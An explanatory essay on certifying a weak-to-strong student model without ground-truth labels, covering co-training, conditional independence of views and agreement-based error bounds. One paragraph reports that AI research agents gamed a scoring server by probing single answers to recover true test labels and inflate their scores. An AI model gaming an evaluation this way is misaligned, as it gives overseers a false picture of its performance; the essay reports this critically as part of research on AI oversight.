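# Co-training and agreement between independent views as a way to certify a student without ground-truth labels

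## The problem of certifying a student, and the idea of two views

Co-training is a machine learning method that trains two classifiers (programs that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes) from a handful of labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Each classifier receives only one kind of information about every input, and its most confident answers become training data for the other. Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University introduced the method in 1998. Later theory showed that if the two kinds of information are independent in a particular sense, the rate at which the classifiers agree on unlabelled inputs limits how often they can be wrong.

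Anyone who trains a model on labels they don't fully trust eventually has to decide whether the model, called the student, has become more accurate than the source of its labels, called the supervisor. The supervisor may be a person, a smaller model, or a hand-written rule. With plenty of true labels, one can test both on the same examples and count their mistakes. But people mostly use imperfect supervisors because they lack true labels, so they usually lack the labels needed for this test too. They need a certificate, which is a statement about error that follows from stated data and stated assumptions and holds with a stated probability.

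### Students that outperform their supervisors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave this situation its current name and form. People now steer models largely by rating their behaviour, and the team at OpenAI expected that to stop working once a model can write, for instance, a million lines of complicated code that no reviewer can follow. They had no superhuman model to experiment on, so they moved the problem down a level and let a small model stand in for the person. They trained the small model on true labels, collected its predictions on fresh examples, and trained a much larger model on those predictions. For comparison they also trained the larger model on true labels, which gave them a "strong ceiling". Their score is the performance gap recovered:

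$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on ground-truth labels. With GPT-4 as the student and a GPT-2-level supervisor, plain training typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. Adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers raised that to nearly 80%. In predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, plain training usually recovered only about 10%.

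All of these figures depend on true labels. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that no such labels will exist for tasks beyond human evaluation, and that they used them for scientific purposes. One of their side experiments shows that even deciding when to stop training is harder without them. When the supervisor is much weaker than the student, the student often improves early in training and then gets worse as it absorbs the supervisor's mistakes. Using the true labels to stop at the best moment raised recovery on language tasks by 15 percentage points over training to the end. They rightly call this cheating, since nobody could do it in the case they care about.

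Training methods have improved a great deal since. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, work from Anthropic that the newsletter Import AI (2026) covered in April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine AI agents to search for better ones. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a chat-preference task and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after 800 cumulative hours. That score should be read with caution, because the agents could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked, and some recovered true labels by changing a single answer and checking whether the score rose. The researchers concede that their test set had in effect become a validation set. Two of the agents' ideas also worked on new mathematics data, and one of those worked on coding data, but one of the agents' best methods gained only 0.5 points on a production-scale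 model, which was within the noise.

The progress is in training, then, and the checking still happens the old way, against held-out true answers.

### What a certificate might claim

"The student is good" can mean at least three things:

1. The student's error rate $e_S$ is below some number, say 5%.
2. The student errs less often than its supervisor, so $e_S < e_W$, where $e_W$ is the supervisor's error rate.
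3. The student is as good as the same model would have been after training on true labels.

Results from Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, show that beating the supervisor, matching a student trained on true labels, and being accurate enough to use are different standards. They trained a small network to predict, from a supervisor's internal activations, whether the supervisor's answer to a question is right, and then trained students only on the answers that scored highest. The small network itself needs labelled questions, though from a different benchmark. In one of their settings, the supervisor answered 52.6% of multiple-choice questions correctly. The student, a much larger model, answered 79.4% correctly before training, 87.1% after training on the filtered answers, and 87.0% when trained on true answers instead. Since the student was better than the supervisor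 from the start, the harder test was matching the result of training on true answers, which it did. Yet it still got about 13% of the questions wrong, which might be far too many for whoever wants to use it.

Conversely, a student that matches its own strong ceiling may still do worse than the supervisor if the task suits the student's architecture badly. Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that, for squared error, beating the supervisor does not imply matching the same student trained on clean labels, or vice versa. PGR shows whether the student beats the supervisor (PGR above 0) and whether it matches its strong ceiling (PGR equal to 1), but not whether its error is small.

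### A hundred examples

Without true labels, the obvious thing to measure is the disagreement rate $d$, the share of unlabelled examples on which student and supervisor give different labels. If two tennis line judges call the same 100 serves and differ on seven, their disagreement rate is 7%, which anyone can calculate from their score sheets without seeing a replay.

Suppose a supervisor sorts 100 emails into spam and not spam and gets 20 of them wrong. A student trains on its labels and ends up disagreeing with it on 20 of the 100. With only two possible labels, exactly one of the pair is right whenever they differ, so each disagreement either repairs one of the supervisor's mistakes or adds a new one. How many the student gets wrong depends on the mix:

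| Disagreements where the student is right | Disagreements where the supervisor is right | Student's errors out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 15 | 30 |
| 0 | 20 | 40 |

The student may be right on all 100 emails or on only 60, and the disagreement rate is 20% in every row. If $g$ is the share of all examples on which the student differs from the supervisor and is right, then

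$$e_S = e_W + d - 2g.$$

Only $d$ is observable. The share $g$ can be anything from zero to the smaller of $e_W$ and $d$, so the student's error can be anywhere from $|e_W - d|$ to $e_W + d$. That range settles none of the three claims. It doesn't establish that the error is below 5%, or whether the student beats the supervisor, which requires more than half of the disagreements to be repairs. It also has no bearing on the strong ceiling, because the calculation doesn't include the student trained on true labels.

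High agreement doesn't show that the student has improved either. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly has $d = 0$ and makes the same 20 mistakes. Burns and colleagues saw a milder form of this: after plain training, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. In the example, such a student might disagree on, say, 12 emails, so it could correct at most 12 of the 20 errors and at least 8 would remain. If the student disagrees on 50 emails, at most 20 of those changes can be corrections, so it gets at least 30 wrong and is worse than its supervisor. Even when $e_W$ is known, then, the disagreement rate can sometimes rule out improvement but can never establish it, and in practice $e_W$ is usually unknown.

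Without further assumptions, neither more unlabelled data nor a cleverer statistic can help, and the table's first row shows why. If we keep every email and every prediction the same but reverse the true labels of the 20 disputed emails, the supervisor has made no mistakes and the student has made 20, yet nothing observable has changed. *After the Federation* (Zhao, 2026) gives a general result: a procedure that sees only inputs and predictions, and sometimes switches to a new model where it differs from the old one, cannot guarantee both that it never does worse and that it does strictly better. Li and Cai construct two worlds with identical unlabelled data. The same student has a squared error 3 units lower than its supervisor's in one world and 1 unit higher in the other. In at least one of these worlds, any procedure without true labels will be wrong about which model is better at least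 half the time. Their proof covers squared error and linear learners, but changing the truth while keeping the observations fixed doesn't depend on either.

There are two ways out: true labels for a few examples, or an assumption.

Audit labels are a small set of trustworthy labels bought for checking and kept out of training, preferably for examples on which the models disagree. Zhao tested this on recognising people's activities from motion sensors, where a new user has to choose between a model trained on their own data and one that also learned from an older system. In a test with only twelve users, always choosing the second model left two of them (16.7%) worse off. Six labels per user, used where the two models disagreed, cut this to one user (8.3%). Using 24 labels did no better on that count, but it raised the average gain.

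### Two views of the same thing

Instead of buying labels, we can assume something about how the two judges arrive at their answers. Agreement between two eyewitnesses is better evidence that a story is true than agreement between two people who read the same newspaper. There is some evidence of a similar effect in language models. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice knowledge questions, a checker of the same size but from a different family flagged a model's errors about as well as a substantially stronger checker did. Difference seems to have mattered more than strength there, although a stronger checker did help on a benchmark of open-ended factual questions.

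Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, turned the intuition into a formal model. Their example is a program that recognises certain kinds of university web page. The words on the page are one source of evidence, and the words in links to the page are another. The phrase "research interests" on a page suggests that it belongs to a member of faculty, and so does a link to it that reads "my advisor". Blum and Mitchell call each source a view, meaning a part or kind of information about an example that one classifier gets and the other doesn't.

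Blum and Mitchell trained two classifiers, one per view, to recognise course home pages, starting from 12 labelled pages. In each round, each classifier labelled the four unlabelled pages it was most confident about and added them to a shared training set. After thirty rounds, the combined classifiers had an error of 5.0%, compared with 11.1% when trained on the 12 pages alone. Blum and Mitchell measured both errors on 263 hand-labelled pages, so confirming this early success still required true labels.

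Blum and Mitchell's theory makes two assumptions about the views. The first is that each view is sufficient, meaning that it contains enough information to determine the true label by itself. Most people can recognise a close friend from either a photograph or a few words on the telephone, so the face and the voice are each sufficient for identifying that friend. On the web, sufficiency would mean that no page has text that marks it as a course page and links that mark it as something else. Blum and Mitchell admit that real data will occasionally violate this assumption.

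Conditional independence given the label is the more demanding assumption. It holds when, once the true label is fixed, knowing one view tells you nothing more about the other. In symbols, with views $x_1$ and $x_2$ and true label $y$,

$$P(x_1 \mid x_2, y) = P(x_1 \mid y).$$

Suppose two people want to know whether a shop is open. One looks for lights in the window and the other telephones. Their findings are correlated because an open shop tends to have its lights on and someone to answer the phone. This correlation is harmless. The assumption is that among open shops, knowing whether the lights are on doesn't help predict whether anyone answers, and that the same holds among closed shops. A power cut would violate this assumption by disabling both the lights and the phone, so the two people would agree that an open shop is closed.

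Blum and Mitchell thought it "somewhat plausible" that the two views of a web page are independent given its label, because the person who writes a page is usually not the person who links to it. But they also doubted that real pages behave this way, because a slight initial hint and enough unlabelled pages would then be all that anyone needed to recover the true classes. A shared cause could also make the views dependent. For example, a department might give all its courses the same template and index them all from one list, so that an unusual page comes with an unusual link.

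*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) is a study of how a student can outperform the labels it trained on, an effect known there as pseudolabel correction. One of its theorems contains Blum and Mitchell's co-training result as a special case. If the supervisor and the student use independent views, the supervisor's mistakes look like random noise to the student, which is why the student can become more accurate than the supervisor. A separate argument uses disagreement between the views to bound the error. Neither argument applies as it stands to the experiments of Burns and colleagues, because the supervisor and the student read the same text. Using either one would require finding a part of each example that is independent of the supervisor's labels once the true label is known, and training the student on that part.

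## How independence turns the supervisor's mistakes into random noise

Blum and Mitchell used conditional independence to prove that a crude rule on one view and many unlabelled examples are enough to learn an accurate classifier on the other view.

### From a crude rule to an accurate classifier

Their example of a crude rule is to guess that a web page is a course home page if it contains the word "handouts". They call a yes-or-no rule $h$ on the first view weakly useful if, for some margin $\gamma$ that isn't vanishingly small,

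- $P(h = 1) \ge \gamma$, so the rule says yes reasonably often, and
- $P(y = 1 \mid h = 1) \ge P(y = 1) + \gamma$, so a yes from the rule makes a true yes noticeably more likely than it was before.

Neither condition requires a low error rate. In Blum and Mitchell's collection, 22% of the pages were course home pages, so a rule that labels every page negative is wrong on only 22% of pages but is useless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "handouts" appears on 10% of pages and that 66% of those are course pages. A rule that labels only those pages positive finds just 30% of the course pages and is wrong on 19% of all pages, barely better than labeling every page negative. But it is weakly useful, because 66% of the pages it selects are course pages, compared with 22% of all pages.

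The proof also needs a learning algorithm that tolerates random label noise. With this kind of noise, each training label is flipped independently with the same probability, which is less than one half. Many learning algorithms tolerate it because, with enough data, the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones in every part of the input space.

The theorem is that if such an algorithm exists for the second view, and the views are independent given the label, then unlabelled data and a weakly useful rule on the first view are enough for learning. "Learning" is meant here in the PAC ("probably approximately correct") sense, which requires that with high probability the error falls below any chosen target, and that the data and computing time needed grow only polynomially. The proof has four steps.

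1. Apply $h$ to the first view of every unlabelled example, and use its answer as the label for the second view.
2. By independence, whether $h$ misses a true positive has nothing to do with what that example's second view looks like. Every positive therefore gets the wrong label with the same probability, $a$, and every negative gets the wrong label with the same probability, $b$.
3. Work out how large $a$ and $b$ can be. Let $p$ be the share of positives, $u$ the share of examples on which $h$ says yes, and $q$ the share of those yeses that are right. Then $a = 1 - qu/p$ and $b = (1-q)u/(1-p)$, and adding them gives
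$$a + b = 1 - \frac{u(q-p)}{p(1-p)} \le 1 - 4\gamma^2,$$
because $u$ and $q - p$ are both at least $\gamma$ and $p(1-p)$ is at most a quarter.
4. Make the two noise rates equal, since the standard algorithms expect a single rate. If $a$ is larger than $b$, change each "no" to "yes" at random with probability $(a-b)/(1+a-b)$. Both rates become $a/(1+a-b)$, which is below one half whenever $a + b < 1$.

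For the "handouts" rule, $a$ is 0.70 and $b$ is about 0.04. After step 4, both rates are about 0.42. Labels that are wrong 42% of the time are poor, but they are still right more often than not for every kind of page, and unlabelled pages are easy to collect.

### What the student can and cannot learn

The same reasoning applies to any supervisor confined to one view. Write $s$ for the supervisor's label. For a student that sees only $x_2$,

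$$P(s=1 \mid x_2) = (1-a)\,P(y=1 \mid x_2) + b\,P(y=0 \mid x_2) = b + (1-a-b)\,P(y=1 \mid x_2).$$

The first equality relies on independence. Without it, the chance that the supervisor misses a positive could vary with $x_2$, so we couldn't write a single number $a$ in front.

With enough data, a student trained to predict the supervisor's labels from $x_2$ learns the left-hand side. If $a + b < 1$, this increases linearly with the true probability, so the student ranks inputs in the correct order. (If $a + b = 1$, it is constant and the student learns nothing, and above 1 the ranking is reversed.) Inputs with the same true probability are also equally likely to get a yes from the supervisor, so $x_2$ contains no pattern that marks the supervisor's mistakes.

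In another of Blum and Mitchell's examples, a program that recognises the US President's face labels television segments, and a student learns from those labels to recognise his voice. The face program fails whenever he turns his head. If turning his head has nothing to do with how he sounds, the missed segments are a random sample of his speech, and the student also gets plenty of similar speech with the correct label. But if he mostly turns his head at noisy outdoor rallies, the student will learn that crowd noise means "not the President".

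*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) uses the same mechanism for a different purpose. It starts with a classifier on features whose relation to the label stays the same across settings, then uses that classifier's labels to train a second one on features whose relation to the label changes. If the two sets of features are independent given the true class, the errors in those labels are random within each class.

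If the student sees the same inputs as a supervisor that always gives the same input the same label, then $P(s=1 \mid x)$ is 0 or 1, and it is wrong wherever the supervisor is wrong. Lang and colleagues therefore object to treating such labels as noisy, because the supervisor mislabels the same inputs every time. They describe a supervisor made of two rules, which labels a document positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that works from word counts can put all its weight on those two words and reproduce every label, including the wrong ones. It then has no basis for labeling a document that contains neither word. A student built on SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns text into numbers representing its meaning, did better than the rules on the documents they covered and reasonably well on the rest.

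A student that shares its supervisor's inputs can still improve on the supervisor, but that depends on the student's design and training, and a more flexible student might improve less. Under independence, the student lacks the information it would need to copy the supervisor's mistakes, however large it is. A very large student could still memorise the wrong labels in its training set, which would hurt its accuracy, but it couldn't predict the supervisor's mistakes on new examples.

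### Where to put the cut-off

The straight line keeps the inputs in the same order but moves the point where "yes" becomes the better answer. If a supervisor misses 30% of positives and wrongly says "yes" to 10% of negatives, then $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, and the formula becomes $0.1 + 0.6\,P(y=1 \mid x_2)$.

| True probability of yes | Probability that the supervisor says yes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
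| 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.70 |

The student should answer yes when the true probability of yes is above 0.5, which is when the supervisor's probability of answering yes is above 0.4. But a student will naturally answer yes only when the supervisor is more likely than not to do so. This moves the cut-off from 0.4 to 0.5, so the student answers yes only when the true probability exceeds two thirds. On an input with a true probability of 0.6, it answers no and is wrong 60% of the time, while yes would be wrong only 40% of the time.

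The right cut-off is $(1 + b - a)/2$, which equals 0.5 only if $a = b$. For the "handouts" rule it is about 0.17. The probability that this rule outputs yes never goes above 0.30, so a student that cuts at 0.5 would output no for every web page.

*Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) proves the general version, that every cut-off on the clean scores has an equivalent cut-off on the noisy ones. Noise of this kind therefore does not change the ordering. The only unknown is the equivalent cut-off, which depends on $a$ and $b$.

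Unlabelled data from two views don't generally determine the supervisor's error rates, $a$ (saying no when the true label is yes) and $b$ (saying yes when it is no). Suppose that, with unlimited data, the supervisor's probability of saying yes ranges from 0.1 to 0.6 across all values of $x_2$. This could happen if $a = 0.3$, $b = 0.1$ and the true probability of yes ranges from 0 to five sixths, or if $a = 0.4$, $b = 0.1$ and the true probability ranges from 0 to 1. The views can be independent given the label in both cases, and the data look identical. But the right cut-off on the supervisor's probability is 0.40 in the first case and 0.35 in the second, so an input at 0.38 should be labelled no in the first and yes in the second.

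We can recover $a$ and $b$ from the data if we also assume that some values of $x_2$ are certain to be positive and others are certain to be negative, because the highest observed probability is then $1 - a$ and the lowest is $b$. This assumption holds whenever the student's view is sufficient. Blanchard and colleagues need only a weaker condition called mutual irreducibility, which means that neither class's distribution of inputs is a mixture containing some of the other's. They also show that exactly one explanation of a given set of noisy data meets this condition and has most labels correct on average, and that it's the one with the most label noise. In the example, this is the second possibility, where the supervisor makes more mistakes. Anyone hoping to show that a student beats its supervisor should be wary of this assumption, because it favours that conclusion and the data can't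 confirm it.

Blum and Mitchell's proof also depends on unknown noise rates, since step 4 uses $a$ and $b$. They try every possible number of flipped labels, train a classifier for each, and compare the classifiers on a separate test set, but they don't specify the score. If the test set has only the rule's own labels, plain agreement is a bad choice, because a classifier that always predicts no disagrees with the "handouts" rule on 10% of pages, while a perfect classifier disagrees with it on 19%.

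A better score is the balanced error, which averages the error rate on the yeses and the error rate on the noes. Blanchard and colleagues cite a proof that the classifier with the lowest balanced error on the noisy labels also has the lowest balanced error on the true ones, whatever the noise rates. On the "handouts" labels, the perfect classifier has a balanced error of about 26%, and the classifier that always says no has 50%. But balanced error counts both classes equally even when one is rare, so the classifier that minimises it may not make the fewest mistakes.

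### Why imitation doesn't spoil the independence

On the training examples, a student trained on the supervisor's labels loses the independence that certification depends on, because it may have memorised those labels.

On fresh examples it doesn't. When training ends, the student is a fixed function of $x_2$, call it $g$, and the supervisor is a fixed function of $x_1$. If a new example has nothing to do with the training set, then its two views are independent given its label, and so are any functions of them:

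$$P(g(x_2) = 1,\ s(x_1) = 1 \mid y) = P(g(x_2) = 1 \mid y)\;P(s(x_1) = 1 \mid y).$$

The classifier $g$ can be produced in any way, whether from the supervisor's labels, from a pretrained model, or through many rounds in which the two classifiers label data for each other, as long as its predictions use only $x_2$.

In practice, independence means measuring agreement on unlabelled examples kept out of training. These examples shouldn't be near-copies of training examples. If someone trains fifty students and picks the one that agrees best with the supervisor on the held-out set, they shouldn't report that same agreement rate, because the selection has made the student depend on the supervisor's labels for that set.

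The student can train on only the examples where the supervisor is confident. *The redundancy of view-redundancy for co-training*, a 2009 blog post, explains that this works because the supervisor's confidence depends only on $x_1$, so within each class the selected examples have the same distribution of $x_2$ as the rest. The class proportions may change, though. If the supervisor is more often confident about positives, they will be overrepresented in the training set, and the student's predicted probabilities will need correcting. This is easy if we know how common each class is, but otherwise requires further assumptions.

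### The limit set by the student's own view

Independence removes the supervisor's noise, but it doesn't add information to the student's input. A student that receives only a broadcast's audio can't detect whether the President is in a silent segment, however many labels it trains on. The lowest error any student can reach from $x_2$ is the average, over $x_2$, of the smaller of $P(y=1 \mid x_2)$ and $P(y=0 \mid x_2)$.

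That limit may be worse than the supervisor. With equally common classes, the supervisor with $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$ has an error rate $e_W$ of 20%. Suppose that, given the second view, the true probability of yes is 0.75 for half the examples and 0.25 for the other half. The best possible student is then wrong 25% of the time, even though it has learned everything its view contains and ignored all of the supervisor's particular mistakes.

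Blum and Mitchell exclude this case by assuming that both views are sufficient, which makes the limit zero. The 2009 post argues that they didn't need to. The step from the supervisor's mistakes to random noise uses only independence, as the formula above confirms, and the post answers two objections. The first is that if neither view is sufficient, we don't know which of the two classifiers to use. The answer is to use both, because under independence their probabilities combine by a simple rule:

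$$P(y \mid x_1, x_2) \propto \frac{P(y \mid x_1)\,P(y \mid x_2)}{P(y)}.$$

(The post leaves out the division by $P(y)$, which is harmless only when the classes are equally common.) The second objection is that without sufficiency, the supervisor may never be confident about any example, which would leave the student with no labels. The student can instead train on all the examples, using the supervisor's scores in place of hard labels. This works as long as the average score differs between the two classes.

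I think the post is right about learning, and Blanchard and colleagues also extend the co-training result to views that don't determine the label. But dropping sufficiency creates two problems. Without it or a similar assumption, we can't determine $a$ and $b$ from the data, so we don't know the cut-off. A combined classifier also uses $x_1$, so it is no longer independent of the supervisor, and its agreement with the supervisor can't serve as evidence that it is accurate. Some recent theory weakens the assumption instead of dropping it. *Efficient Generalization via Multimodal Co-Training Under Data Scarcity and Distribution Shift* (Pan and Woodard, 2025) requires each view to allow a classifier with some small error, and still assumes full conditional independence.

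Sufficiency can't replace independence. The post gives the example of copying every feature so that the second view duplicates the first. If the first view is sufficient, so is the second, but training on the supervisor's labels then amounts to training a classifier on its own output.

### How much of the saving comes from the assumption alone

With independent views and plenty of unlabelled data, co-training needs almost no labels. In *Supervised Learning and Co-training*, Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi asked how much of this is due to the unlabelled data and how much to the independence assumption. They worked out how many labelled examples a learner would need if it had the assumption but no unlabelled data.

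The answer depends on the target error $\epsilon$ and on the VC dimension $v$ of the set of candidate classifiers. The VC dimension measures the set's flexibility as the largest number of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible way. The figures below ignore constants and logarithmic factors, and the last column assumes $v = 10$ for both views and a target error of 1%.

| Setting | Labels needed | Example |
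|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning, no assumption about views | $v/\epsilon$ | 1,000 |
| Independent, sufficient views, labelled data only | $\sqrt{v_1 v_2/\epsilon}$ | 100 |
| Independent, sufficient views, plus unlabelled data | 1 | 1 |

The square root arises because the learner has two chances to get each example right. After $m$ labelled examples, classifiers consistent with the data still disagree on roughly a share $v/m$ of inputs in each view. The learner can go wrong only on examples where they disagree in both views. Under independence, and if neither class is rare, these make up a share of about $(v/m)^2$. Setting this equal to $\epsilon$ gives $m = v/\sqrt{\epsilon}$.

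Independence helps less when one class is rare. Suppose each view leaves 1% of all examples unsettled, and all of them are positives. If half of all examples are positive, each view leaves 2% of the positives unsettled, so both views leave 0.04% of the positives unsettled, or 0.02% of all examples. If only 2% of examples are positive, each view leaves half of the positives unsettled, and both leave a quarter of them unsettled. That is 0.5% of all examples, 25 times as many. Darnstädt and colleagues note that class balance makes no significant difference in ordinary PAC learning.

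The single label in the last row comes from an earlier result of Balcan and Blum. A footnote in Blum and Mitchell's paper helps to explain it. If the views are independent and sufficient, any positive first view can occur with any positive second view, and likewise for negatives. The only pairs of classifiers that never disagree are then the true pair, the same pair with yes and no swapped, and the two trivial pairs that give every example the same answer. If we know that both classes exist, we can rule out the trivial pairs, and one label is enough to tell the true pair from the swapped one.

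In the example, the assumption cuts the number of labels needed by a factor of ten before the learner uses any unlabelled data, and unlabelled data cut it by another factor of a hundred. The first saving can disappear under a weaker assumption than independence. Darnstädt and colleagues tried a weaker condition that still makes one label enough when unlabelled data are plentiful. They found a problem, learning the boundaries of a box in many dimensions, where a learner with only labelled data saves no labels under this condition.

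## The bound on error from agreement

Unlabelled data from two independent views can put an upper bound on the error rates of the supervisor and the student, though they don't generally reveal how often the supervisor is wrong. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001) proved this bound in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, three years after Blum and Mitchell's paper. Blum and Mitchell's theorem offers no way to measure a particular classifier's performance from unlabelled data, and it has little connection to the procedure they ran. Collins and Singer had meanwhile suggested training two classifiers to agree as often as possible, without proving that agreement was useful.

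The new theorem still assumes that the views are independent given the label, but it doesn't require either view to be sufficient. Dasgupta and colleagues give an example from language where independence holds exactly. Suppose a random grammar generates sentences by selecting a type of phrase, such as a person's name, and then filling it in without regard to the surrounding words. If the label is the phrase type, the phrase and its context are independent given the label. They concede that real data satisfy the assumption only approximately, at best.

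### Classifiers that may decline to answer

The theorem covers partial rules, which are classifiers that either give an example one of $k$ labels or abstain by returning $\bot$. A partial rule's error is the share of its labels that are wrong. Blum and Mitchell's classifiers already abstained in this way when they labelled only the pages they were most confident about.

Forcing a classifier to guess when it would otherwise decline can hide how good it is. Suppose there are two equally common classes and a million unlabelled examples. One classifier labels all of them correctly. The other labels one example in a thousand, also correctly, and declines the rest. If the second classifier flips a coin instead of declining, it is right 50.05% of the time. An estimate of its accuracy from a million examples has a standard error of 0.05 percentage points, so we can hardly distinguish it from guessing.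 But on the thousand examples it labels, it always agrees with the first classifier, and the theorem limits its error on each class to less than 8%.

### The theorem

Let $h_1$ be the classifier under test, which reads only the view $x_1$, and let $h_2$ read only $x_2$. To certify a student, take the student as $h_1$ and its supervisor as $h_2$. For each label $i$, collect the unlabelled examples that $h_2$ labels $i$ and that $h_1$ labels at all. Let $n_i$ be their number and $\hat d_i$ the share of them to which $h_1$ gives a label other than $i$:

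$$\hat d_i = \hat P(h_1 \ne i \mid h_2 = i,\ h_1 \ne \bot).$$

The hat marks a frequency in the sample, as opposed to the true probability $d_i$. The sampling term limits how far apart the two can be:

$$\epsilon_i = \sqrt{\frac{(|h_1| + |h_2|)\ln 2 + \ln(2k/\delta)}{2 n_i}}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the chance of failure we are willing to accept, such as 5%, and $|h|$ is the number of bits needed to write down the rule $h$ in a language chosen in advance. In this language, no rule's description may be the beginning of another's.

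The margin for label $i$ is the agreement rate minus the disagreement rate, less an allowance for sampling error in both:

$$\gamma_i = (1 - \hat d_i) - \hat d_i - 2\epsilon_i = 1 - 2\hat d_i - 2\epsilon_i.$$

For each true label $y$, let $f(y)$ be the label that $h_1$ gives most often to examples whose true label is $y$. If $h_1$ labels most spam correctly, $f(\text{spam})$ is "spam".

The theorem guarantees the following with probability at least $1 - \delta$, for all pairs of rules at once. If $\gamma_i > 0$ for every label $i$, then $f$ matches each true label with a different predicted label, and for every $i$

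$$P(h_1 \ne i \mid f(Y) = i,\ h_1 \ne \bot) \;\le\; \frac{\hat d_i + \epsilon_i}{\gamma_i}.$$

The left-hand side is the error of $h_1$ within one true class, among the examples it labels. This error isn't conditioned on $h_2$, so the bound also covers examples that $h_2$ declined to label. The independence assumption justifies this, because within a class, $h_2$ abstaining doesn't change the probability that $h_1$ is wrong. Exchanging the two rules gives a bound for $h_2$.

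### Why agreement limits error

Two classifiers $h_1$ and $h_2$ with independent views have only the true label $Y$ in common. By the data-processing inequality, they therefore can't share more information with each other than either shares with $Y$. If each classifier labels half of all examples "yes" and they disagree on 3%, they share about 0.81 bits of information. With two equally common classes, the true label carries one bit, and each classifier must carry at least 0.81 bits of information about it. At 26% disagreement, the classifiers share only about 0.17 bits, so each may carry very little information about the label.

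The proof itself works with probabilities.

1. Sampling. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every $\hat d_i$ is within $\epsilon_i$ of the true $d_i$. This follows from a standard bound on how far a frequency strays from its probability, applied to every label and every pair of rules. Then $1 - 2d_i \ge \gamma_i$, so a positive margin means that $h_1$ really does agree with $h_2$ on more than half of the examples that $h_2$ labels $i$.

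2. Matching. Those examples come from one or more true classes. Within a class, independence means that the chance of $h_1$ giving the label $i$ doesn't depend on what $h_2$ did. The overall agreement rate is therefore an average of the classes' own rates, and an average above one half needs at least one class above one half. So for each predicted label there is a true class to which $h_1$ gives that label most of the time. No class can serve two predicted labels, since both can't have more than half. With $k$ labels and $k$ classes, the match is one to one.

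3. Purity. Let $\pi_i$ be the share of these examples that truly belong to the class matched with $i$. In every other class, $h_1$ usually gives that class's own label, so it disagrees with $h_2$ more often than it agrees. Examples from those classes can only lower the difference between agreement and disagreement, and examples from the right class can raise it to at most $\pi_i$. Therefore $\pi_i \ge 1 - 2d_i \ge \gamma_i$.

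4. Division. Let $a_i$ be the error of $h_1$ within the class matched with $i$, the quantity we want. By independence, $h_1$ errs at this same rate on the members of the class that $h_2$ labelled $i$. Those errors are all disagreements, so $\pi_i a_i \le d_i$. Hence
$$a_i \le \frac{d_i}{\pi_i} \le \frac{\hat d_i + \epsilon_i}{\gamma_i}.$$

The second, third and fourth steps depend on independence. If the classifiers tended to make the same mistakes, $h_1$ could err more often on the examples that $h_2$ also got wrong, and none of those mistakes would appear as disagreements.

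The requirement that every label have a positive margin also rules out classifiers that agree only because they give every input the same label. Two spam filters that let everything through agree on 100% of emails but miss all of the spam. Since neither ever outputs "spam", $n_i$ is zero for that label, the sampling term is infinite, and the theorem doesn't apply.

### Which label is which

The theorem shows that $f$ is a one-to-one matching, but not which one. Renaming the classes changes nothing in the unlabelled data, so only labels could identify the matching, as with the true and swapped pairs of classifiers. With $k$ classes there are $k!$ possible namings, all of which fit the data equally well.

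Suppose a company sorts customer messages into ten categories, and someone swaps the codes for "refund" and "billing" in the supervisor's instructions. The supervisor would mislabel nearly every message in both categories. A student trained on its labels would learn the same swap from its own view, and the two would agree as often as if the codes had been right.

A few true labels are usually enough to determine which of $h_1$'s labels corresponds to which true class. Take two classes, and suppose the theorem limits the error of $h_1$ in each class to 3%, up to naming. Then $h_1$ matches the true label on at least 97% of the examples it labels if the names are right, and on at most 3% if they are reversed. Checking the true label of one random example that $h_1$ labels therefore identifies the naming with at most a 3% chance of a mistake, and a majority vote over three such examples reduces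 that to about 0.3%.

With more classes, a random sample might miss the rare ones. It is better to pick an example that $h_2$ has labelled $i$, and to which $h_1$ has also given some label, and get its true label. By the third step of the proof, this label is the correct name for $i$ with probability at least $\gamma_i$. Ten classes need nine such labels, because the last name follows by elimination. If the margins are modest, they need a few times as many.

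We can replace the audit labels with an assumption about the supervisor, because a student normally takes its class names from it. With two classes, it is enough to assume that the supervisor is right more often than wrong. With more classes, we have to assume that the supervisor's most common answer for each class is correct, and the swapped codes would violate that assumption.

### What the bound is worth

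Suppose the two classes are equally common, each classifier has the same error rate in both classes, both label everything, and we have so much data that sampling error is negligible. Write $e_1$ and $e_2$ for the two error rates. The classifiers disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so

$$d = e_1(1 - e_2) + e_2(1 - e_1) = e_1 + e_2 - 2e_1e_2,$$

and every $d_i$ equals $d$. The bound in the theorem becomes

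$$\frac{d}{1 - 2d}.$$

| True error rates | Disagreement rate $d$ | Bound on either error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% and 1% | 2.96% | 3.15% |
| 5% and 5% | 9.5% | 11.7% |
| 10% and 5% | 14% | 19.4% |
| 20% and 10% | 26% | 54% |

The bound is good for accurate classifiers. In the first row it is just above the sum of the two error rates, and computing it requires no true labels beyond the one or two that determine which class has which name. In the last row it is useless, because guessing between two labels is wrong only half the time. The bound reaches 50% when the classifiers disagree on a quarter of the examples. Beyond that point it is weaker than the second step of the proof, which already puts the error in each class below one half.

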